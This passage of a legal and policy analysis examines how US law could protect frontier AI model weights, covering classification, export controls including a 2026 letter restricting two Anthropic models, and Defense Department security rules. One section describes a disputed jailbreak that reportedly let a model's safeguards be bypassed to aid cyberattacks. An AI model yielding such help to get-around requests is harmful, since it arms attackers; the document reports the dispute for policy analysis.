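The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen closed weights. A foreign intelligence service that had them would have good reason to keep quiet, and a developer might not notice the theft or decide not to announce it. Google found Ding's earlier uploads only after he had promoted his startup at an investor conference, publicity that a more careful thief would have avoided.

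## Whether a private company's model weights can be classified

The files Ding took from Google had no known link to the government, so officials ordinarily could not have classified them. The same is true of most frontier weights, but that could change because federal agencies now buy frontier models, adapt them and run them on classified networks, which can give the government an interest in particular copies. Two laws, one on nuclear data and one on patents, also let officials keep some privately created information secret.

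### Weights trained for commercial sale

Suppose a company trains a model with its own money to sell to the public. The weights could easily fall within one of the categories in Obama's 2009 order, which include scientific and technological matters and "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems." If the model was good at breaking into computers, an official could also describe the damage a theft would do. But the government does not own the weights, and the company did not produce them for the government, so an official could classify them only if they were under government control.

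Under the order, "control" means the authority of the agency that originated information, or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company exports its weights, but it did not originate them, so its power over exports probably isn't control in this sense. If it were, officials could classify almost any private technology that export law covers.

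A model trained privately on public web pages and licensed books also fails both parts of the NISPOM's test for information that a company originates outside any classified contract. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition, which could matter if they classified one company's model but not its rivals'.

A president could drop the government-interest condition, since it comes from an executive order, not a statute. But an executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and contractors follow the NISPOM because they have agreed to. A developer with no such agreement would have no obvious duty to obey. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, Mark and Scher (2025) concluded that agencies would need new legislation to require government approval for AI models. A duty to treat privately owned weights as state secrets would probably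 require new legislation too.

### Models trained or adapted under a defense contract

When the Defense Department pays a company to train a model, the company produces the weights for the government, so an official may classify them if the order's other conditions are met. The weights could be classified even if the company kept the intellectual property, because the order requires only one kind of government interest.

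Agencies are more likely to adapt an existing model. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in the military and intelligence agencies, allows them to use customized models where an ordinary commercial product is unsuitable. One way to customize a model is fine-tuning, or training it further on new data.

An agency might hire a company to fine-tune a commercial model on Secret intelligence reports. Models can memorize parts of their training data, so someone who obtained the new weights might be able to recover passages from the reports. Obama's order does not mention weights, but under the cautious reading of its rule on derivative classification, the fine-tuned weights are Secret too.

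The company's original weights contain nothing from the reports, so they would stay unclassified. Some kinds of fine-tuning change every weight and produce a second full-sized file, which the agency could classify. Others leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a much smaller file called an adapter, in which case the agency could classify only the adapter. In both cases, most of the classified model's abilities come from weights that the company still holds as a commercial product, so a foreign intelligence service could get most of those abilities by stealing the commercial version.

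The company's main model could be classified only if the government helped produce it or the company put classified material into the main training data. Few companies would put classified material there, because they could no longer sell the model to the public.

### A commercial model on a classified network

OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year and was running OpenAI's o3 model. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine, and its planned uses include studying how plutonium ages. An OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, had brought the weights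 in locked metal briefcases, according to a news article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

OpenAI was selling public access to o3 at the same time. The laboratory did not give the legal status of its copy in its announcement, but moving a file onto a classified network does not by itself satisfy the order's conditions for classification. Commercial operating systems also run on classified networks and are not considered classified.

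The copy of o3 on Venado still gets much of the protection that classified information does, because the machine also holds classified information. To steal the copy from Venado, a thief would have to get past the measures that protect nuclear weapons research. In a March notice, the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, reminded agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into an AI system that connects to an environment not accredited for it, and that all the usual safeguarding and access rules apply (ISOO, 2026).

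It also matters whether the model's weights change while the laboratory uses it. The notice distinguishes "closed" AI systems, which do not change unless someone deliberately modifies them, from "open" ones, which may update their internal parameters as they take in new information. A closed copy of o3 could answer questions about plutonium for years, and its weights would remain identical to OpenAI's, even if the questions and answers were classified. If the laboratory trained the copy on weapons data, the case for classifying the resulting weights would be much stronger.

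The same file can therefore be under a nuclear laboratory's security in New Mexico and a company's own security everywhere else. This protects the laboratory's data but does little to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief can target the copy that is easiest to reach.

Classification applies to information, not to a particular disk. An official might try to classify the Los Alamos copy on the grounds that the government controls it, but OpenAI would have the same information on its own servers. Under Obama's order, an unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information. That provision would not help the official much, because a company that uses its own product has not made an unauthorized disclosure.

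### Restricted Data and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information regardless of who owns it. This category, called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has removed it from the category. This applies even if the creator is a private person who has never worked for the government.

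According to Mark and Scher, only one court has directly addressed the born-secret doctrine. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication at the government's request, reasoning that the First Amendment did not protect information destructive enough to endanger life itself. A newspaper then published a letter on the same subject and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is constitutional.

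Like Morland, a language model could learn facts from public text and combine them into a weapon design that the Department of Energy considers restricted. A prosecutor could argue that such a model's weights are themselves data concerning nuclear weapons. But this reading would cover every sufficiently capable model, including those anyone can download, even though most of what a general-purpose model learns has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. A model trained on warhead designs would fit the act much better. The act would also not cover many of the dangers that concern officials, such as cyberattacks.

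Congress could write a similar law for AI. Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, by which they mean scientific findings rather than weights. A born-secret rule for weights would also be difficult in practice, because developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the weights might become secret when uncleared engineers and a cloud provider already had them. To prevent this, the law would have to require clearances and approved data centers before training began, when nobody could be sure how capable the model would be.

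### Invention secrecy

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but only once someone seeks a patent. The patent office shows defense agencies any application whose publication might harm national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. In peacetime, an order lasts for up to a year, though officials can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation. Someone who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

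The act is a poor fit for weights because the patent office reviews only what is filed, and developers do not need to include weights in a patent application. A company might patent a training method or a chip design, but it protects a closed model's weights by not disclosing them. The act could still keep a new training method secret if the developer tried to patent it, which could matter because a rival who learned the method might be able to train a similar model.

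### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that applies classification to the testing of commercial models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) requires agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

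These tests raise no ownership problem, because the government produces them. Officials can also classify the results. If the NSA finds that a commercial model can break into a certain kind of network, the NSA's report is government information even though the model is private. Secrecy is useful because published tests of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

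The review is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, the section on this review cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order does not classify any weights, but it requires protections for the models that developers submit, including cybersecurity, nondisclosure terms and measures against insider threats. These protections cover the government's access to a model, not the security of the developer's own servers. The terms must also protect the developer's intellectual property, which suggests that testing a model does not give the government control of its weights. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

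The White House said it had completed the framework by its August deadline, but it had not published the framework by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that month that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Campus Technology reported that the framework excludes open models. On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration to explain who would decide whether a model was a national security risk and how a developer could appeal.

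The order could still bring AI companies closer to the classification system, because it directs agencies to share assessments with developers where appropriate. A company that stored classified assessments would have to become a cleared contractor, but the NISPOM would require it to protect only the assessments, not the weights.

That boundary could become less clear if the company used a classified finding to retrain the model, for example to make it refuse a kind of attack that only the government's tests had revealed. The new weights would arguably incorporate classified information, and an official might also argue that the government had helped produce them. Officials have good reason not to make such a claim, because it would discourage companies from joining a voluntary program.

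No public order or formal proposal from 2026 appears to classify a commercial developer's weights. The public text of NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days after the executive order, does not, but it called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the annex's contents are unknown. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) recommends published hazard levels modeled on those for nuclear facilities, safeguards for each level, and independent examiners inside AI companies.

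### The case for classification and clearances

Mark and Scher call research classification a sound policy, though they do not say it should be a priority. They argue that it could keep dangerous methods from malicious actors and valuable ones from rival countries, and they compare advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to weights, because someone who steals them does not need to train the model.

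Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Accepting this does not require supporting classification. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that protecting AI secrets from foreign governments would eventually require security clearances, extreme vetting and work in facilities built for classified information.

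Classifying model weights would make the whole NISPOM apply at once, including outside inspections. Google had strong monitoring but missed Ding's uploads for more than a year, and no government reviewer was responsible for finding out why. Classification would also make theft easier to prosecute, as it would have in Chung's case if the documents he took had been classified.

Requiring clearances without classifying the weights is difficult because the NISPOM ties clearances to a real need for classified information. The NSA's assessments might justify clearances for the few employees who read them, but not for everyone who can copy the weights. A broader requirement would need a new law or a contract condition. For now, NSPM-11 directs agencies to offer "willing" companies help with vetting their staff, along with technical support like that given to defense contractors.

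### Foreign staff, customers and open research

Critics have had no formal proposal to classify weights to argue against, so most of their objections come from disputes over related measures.

Classifying a company's model weights would restrict its foreign staff's access to them, because the NISPOM gives non-citizens at most limited access to classified information. An export-control order in June 2026 gave some idea of the disruption. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Classification would also exclude American employees who lacked a clearance or a need to know. A company could limit the disruption by letting most of its staff use a model without access to its weights,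 but this would be hard to do for the researchers who train models.

Customers would be affected as well. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone in response to the June order. The department withdrew the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*.

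A company could in principle keep its weights secret and still sell the model's answers, since customers never see the weights. But servers holding classified weights would need approval for classified information, and connecting them to millions of customers over the internet would defeat much of the purpose. Officials would also have to decide whether each answer disclosed something about the classified weights. The five senators argued that even unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments toward Chinese alternatives.

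Researchers outside the companies would lose access too, including those who study a model's weights to learn why it behaves as it does. Obama's order partly guards against this by barring officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. But that would not help much with a frontier model, because officials could easily argue that it is related to national security.

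### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, courts presume that a government ban on publication is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that a classification label raises this constitutional problem only when the government enforces it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They doubt that predictions about future AI would meet this standard, since the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do but has no comparable evidence for AI.

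That argument concerns research papers, which are clearly speech, whereas weights may not be. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, relying on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about whether the government could require an export license for encryption software. As they read it, the Ninth Circuit protected source code that a mathematician had written for other people to read, but not the machine-readable version. The decision is not binding precedent, and later courts have often upheld restrictions on software because of what it does. In 2008, an Arizona court allowed the prosecution of an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

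An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because of how developers make them and what they are made of. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a more moderate position. It expresses doubt that a model's outputs are communications from one human to another, but accepts that a law regulating weights could still be unconstitutional.

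Rozenshtein's distinction seems more persuasive for the weights themselves, since nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) suggests that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. Courts have required licensing systems that restrict speech to provide clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and have put the burden of justifying a denial on the government. The classification system was not built to meet these requirements. People who think something is wrongly classified can challenge it within the agency and then before an interagency panel, and the test for classifying weights would be secret if officials used the NSA's threshold.

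The free-speech objection is much stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer that wants to publish its weights can say that the government is silencing it. If a developer keeps its weights secret, a rule about how to store them would restrict little speech, since the developer is not trying to communicate them to anyone.

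## Export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

Export law can restrict information that a company owns outright, whereas classification requires a government interest in the information. Prosecutors used export law to convict Mak over two unclassified papers, and it is the most obvious federal law to apply to private model weights. The Commerce Department has applied it to AI models twice. In January 2025 it put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list. In June 2026 it sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use two of its models. Both measures have since ended. The 2025 rule set requirements for how some companies guarded weights, mostly as a condition of holding them abroad, while the 2026 letter covered only who could have access.

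### The control on closed weights

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. Most of the rule concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also added a control on the weights of what BIS (2025) called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The rule placed these weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 on the Commerce Department's control list.

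The entry covered a model's weights, or "parameters", if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations (single calculations) to train it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. Later rounds of training counted toward the total, as the National Law Review explained, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

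A company needed a license to export these weights to any country. Officials would presume against granting one to recipients based outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an archive of AI policy documents. A foreign company that trained a covered model abroad, in a data center full of chips subject to American export controls, would also have needed permission to send the weights anywhere.

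The rule did not require a license for deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 partners. Google could therefore have given an employee like Ding access to covered weights without a license.

Open-weight models were exempt because the EAR do not apply to published information. Weights derived from an open model were also exempt, except for some that had gone through additional training. A license requirement would have achieved little for open weights, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Mak's trial showed how hard it can be to decide whether a technical paper is public. This is usually easier to decide for weights, because it depends on whether anyone can download the file.

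A closed model was also exempt if its developer had used fewer operations to train it than it would take to train a model that matched the best open one on a combination of widely used benchmarks. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was over the original threshold.

The threshold would therefore rise as developers published better models, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted. This makes sense as policy, because controlling a closed model does little good when anyone can download a better one. But the best published model did not have to be American, so the end of the control depended partly on foreign companies. A Chinese lab could have ended the license requirement for an American company's weights by publishing a stronger model.

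The test would have been awkward to apply because nobody knows exactly how many operations a given level of ability requires, and the number tends to fall as training methods improve. A developer could classify its own model, or ask BIS to confirm that the model was exempt.

### Security conditions for weights abroad

Under a license exception, a company based in the United States or one of the partners could send covered weights to its facilities in most countries without applying for a license, if it stored them at a site that met certain security requirements. The exception did not apply to Macau or to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Companies had to meet the same requirements to become "validated end-users", which could receive advanced chips for their data centers without a separate license for each shipment.

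A site had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's security program for cloud services that hold unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year and make the result available to BIS. The core server areas could not have windows. The site also needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time.

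Under the requirements specific to model weights, the company had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one for querying the model.

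A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, illustrates that limit. The file is two terabytes, and copying it over six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that sends each user 500 bytes of text a second would reach that rate with about 250 people using it at once. Any popular service would therefore have needed the narrow channel.

The company also had to run an insider-threat program and plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It was supposed to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country, and to look more closely at people who had worked for companies based in one. For validated end-users, the rule took its test for foreign ownership, control or influence from the NISPOM.

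These safeguarding rules applied only to companies that wanted to send weights abroad under the exception or become validated end-users. A developer that did neither could keep its weights on an ordinary server in Virginia, and the rule set no requirements for protecting them. According to Faegre Drinker, the storage conditions were meant to protect advanced models in places with a heightened risk of diversion, but Ding took his files from the internal network of an American company.

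The conditions also did not prevent a company from publishing its weights on purpose. A final clause in the guidelines said so expressly.

### Non-enforcement and removal from the regulations

Companies never had to meet these conditions. The rule took effect in January 2025, but BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it and a year to comply with the security requirements. On May 13, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and planned to replace it.

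The announcement did not repeal anything, because a repeal required the department to issue another rule. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to submit a rule to Congress before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it. Commerce replied that its press release was only a first step toward repeal. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision dated May 12, GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which had not happened yet. But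 it found that Commerce should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress, because that policy was final and applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered.

GAO also stated that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and Commerce had acknowledged that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. But GAO's decision did not restore enforcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to make risk-based decisions about whether to comply. A developer could probably ignore the entry for weights safely as long as officials kept to their non-enforcement policy, but had no guarantee that they would.

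A BIS interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The storage conditions for weights applied to weights "specified in ECCN 4E091", so they no longer cover anything. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still revise the rule.

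Closed weights are probably still subject to the EAR in general, because nobody has published them, but the standing requirement for a license to send them to any country is gone. BIS can still impose a license requirement on a single company by writing to it, as it did with Anthropic five months before it removed the entry.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license for any export of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Access by any foreign national counted as an export, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for a voluntary review of frontier models.

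Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without public notice or comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, usually with specific recipients in mind, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The article also contrasts the letter with the department's complaint in May 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would have stifled American innovation.

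The letter cited two legal grounds, as Mayer Brown explained. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. That section allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other was a section of the EAR that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

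The military-intelligence section is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreign national, including a Canadian accountant who used Fable for spreadsheets. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on these grounds. The emerging-technology section is broader, but it concerns controls on exports and similar transfers, so it doesn't settle whether using a model over the internet is an export.

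Commerce did not rely on the entry for model weights. Harvard Law Review suggested that Commerce could not use it because BIS had rescinded the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but GAO had concluded a month before the letter that the rule was still in effect. The entry would not have achieved what Commerce wanted anyway, because it covered only weights and exempted regular employees, and the Diffusion Rule's data center guidelines expressly allowed remote use of models.

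Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the effect on Anthropic's staff could also have been serious. Some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government were foreign nationals, and a lasting restriction would make it much harder for American AI companies to hire from abroad.

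### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government worried that users could jailbreak Fable, meaning get around its safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness," according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

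Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

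The company also argued that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It said companies would have to stop releasing new models if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. It still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Both sides agreed that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagreed about how much harm the bypass could do, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's strongest point is its comparison with GPT-5.5, since restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But the company had an interest in playing down the flaw, and the government did not publish the demonstration. Just Security reported speculation that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the Department of War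 had labeled it a supply-chain risk in February.

Neither account involved stolen weights. The government objected to what customers could make the model do on Anthropic's own servers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's monitoring, but the letter did not require the company to store the weights differently, log access to them or vet its American staff.

Cutting off foreign employees might have reduced the number of people who could copy the weights. But nationality is a crude test for deciding whom to cut off. Chung had been an American citizen for more than 30 years when the FBI searched his house, so a similar order to Boeing would not have affected him.

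### Exemptions, a lawsuit and the withdrawal

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the department's authority under the statute, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

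Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that relaxed the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter exempted certain "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown noted that the second letter gave no exemptions for Fable 5, the model that Legion LegalTech used.

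Commerce withdrew the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. The withdrawal gave Legion LegalTech most of what it wanted, so the court may never need to decide whether the department had authority to issue the letter.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A developer hosts a model when it runs the model on its own servers and lets customers use it over the internet. Tech Policy Press pointed out that American frontier developers typically use servers in the United States, so customers abroad can use a model without its weights leaving the country. The Commerce Department's authority over Fable and Mythos depended on whether it was controlling access to the models or the weights themselves.

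The weights themselves are the easiest case. Rozenshtein called them the actual technology, and Harvard Law Review agreed that giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a deemed export. Commerce also classified weights as technology in 2025, as the "E" in 4E091 indicates. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. If a court decided that weights were more like object code, a developer could show them to foreign staff in the United States without a license. Now that 4E091 has been removed, the classification of weights as technology is a little less certain.

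The letter therefore had its strongest legal basis where it applied to foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. That part was among the first that Commerce dropped for Mythos 5.

Ordinary customers are much harder to bring under the law, because they send questions and receive answers without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown took the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have that power.

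Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out an argument for the government's side, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This explains why the government might want to control access to a model. But even if the model is controlled technology, not every answer it gives is necessarily a transfer of that technology.

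A more specific argument is that if a foreign lab can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a process called distillation, selling the lab access may be close to handing over the technology. A counterargument in Harvard Law Review is that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the rules don't treat showing someone object code as a deemed export. Distillation may be easier in practice than this comparison implies. But it takes a very large number of questions, so it would better justify limits on heavy users than a ban on all foreigners.

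Rozenshtein also suggested that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. If a model gave a foreign user working instructions for a controlled hacking tool, the answer might well qualify, and the company would clearly have released it to that user. This is probably the government's best theory, but it supports a much narrower order because most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The June letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and did not identify the controlled items they would help someone make or use.

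Under the existing rules, Commerce probably lacked the power to stop ordinary foreign customers from using a hosted model. Congress could change that by passing a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

In November, BIS issued a rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips by regulating the hardware rather than treating the access itself as an export. BIS (2026) said it issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them this way. It could make it harder for Chinese companies to train models on rented American chips or to run a large stolen model, but it does not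 require anyone to protect model weights.

### The same weights under both measures

The table compares what each measure, as first issued, would have required of a hypothetical American developer that had a closed model large enough to fall under the 2025 entry and received a letter like Anthropic's.

| What the developer does | Diffusion Rule | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weights on a poorly secured server in Virginia | No license or storage duty | No license or storage duty |
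| Lets a permanent employee from India work with the weights in Virginia | No license | License |
| Copies the weights to its own data center in Brazil | No individual license if the site met the security conditions | License |
| Sells a copy of the weights to a Brazilian company | License, with a presumption of denial | License |
| Lets people in Brazil use the model over the internet | No license | License |

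The Diffusion Rule did more to protect weights than the letter did, although the letter restricted more activities. The rule gave the developer a reason to secure its Brazilian site, because good security there meant it did not have to apply for a license. The letter gave it no such reason, because the site's security did not affect whether the developer complied.

The weights of American frontier models are mostly stored on servers in the United States, but neither measure would have made the server in Virginia safer. A spy who copied the weights and sent them to China would have broken export law under either measure, much as Mak did.

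### China's draft controls

China has begun to control exports of its own AI technology. In Announcement No. 48 of October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)). That technology could well include the models' weights. Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft leaves out technology that is already public, and a ministry spokesperson said companies that want to open-source AI technology would get nearly automatic approval (Phoenix, 2026). Unlike the June letter, it separates transferring technology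 from providing access to it, and leaves some digital services outside its controls on large models (EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026)). The public could comment until November 15, but companies already have to register before they export anything on the draft list, mainly by reporting the technology's sender, recipient, destination, purpose and value. The announcement covers transfers and does not set rules for how Chinese developers guard their weights at home.

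## Security duties that apply to holders of model weights

Other laws have started to fill the gap that export law leaves around weights stored in the United States. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Defense Department to write security rules for the AI it acquires, including model weights. California and New York have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish how they secure their weights and to follow what they publish. The European Union requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models offered there.

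As of early December 2026, the Defense Department does not appear to have issued its rules. Until it does, a developer with a purely commercial model faces no minimum level of weight security under American law except the one it sets for itself.

### What Section 1513 orders

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets policy for the military. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI the department has acquired. The section defines that AI to include the components involved in developing and deploying a system, such as source code, training data, the methods used to build it, and its "numerical parameters (including model weights)".

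The framework must address theft, tampering, poisoned training data and insider threats, among other risks. Security must be proportional to the harm that could follow if someone stole or altered the technology. By contrast, nearly every contractor that holds CUI has to meet the same 110 requirements.

For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of "national security systems". This legal category covers government systems that handle classified information, intelligence work or the command of forces. A company might therefore have to guard some unclassified commercial weights about as closely as the government guards a classified network. The 2025 export rule required less, because its main standard, FedRAMP High, is meant for unclassified data.

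To make the framework binding, the Secretary must amend the DFARS, the department's purchasing rules, "or take other similar action". The framework should build on existing ones as far as feasible, including CMMC and NIST's 800 series of security publications. Requiring AI companies to follow NIST 800-171 would not be enough, because that standard protects CUI, and weights that a company developed for itself usually aren't CUI. A new clause would have to name the weights as something the contractor must protect.

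The provision on insider threats lists risks from the "workforce of the Department of Defense" but, oddly, not from the contractor's own staff, who are much more likely to be able to copy the weights. The list isn't exhaustive, and it includes theft, so the department could still require companies to vet and monitor their engineers.

### Which copies of a commercial model it would reach

Section 1513 covers AI "acquired by" the department but does not define "acquired". Suppose a developer sells the department a model that it also sells to the public. If the department runs a copy on its own classified network, Section 1513 almost certainly covers that copy.

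Section 1513 probably applies even if military staff only use the model over the internet, on the developer's servers. The developer could argue that the department has acquired only a service, but federal purchasing rules generally treat buying a service as an acquisition, and Congress applied the section to companies that deploy, store or host covered AI.

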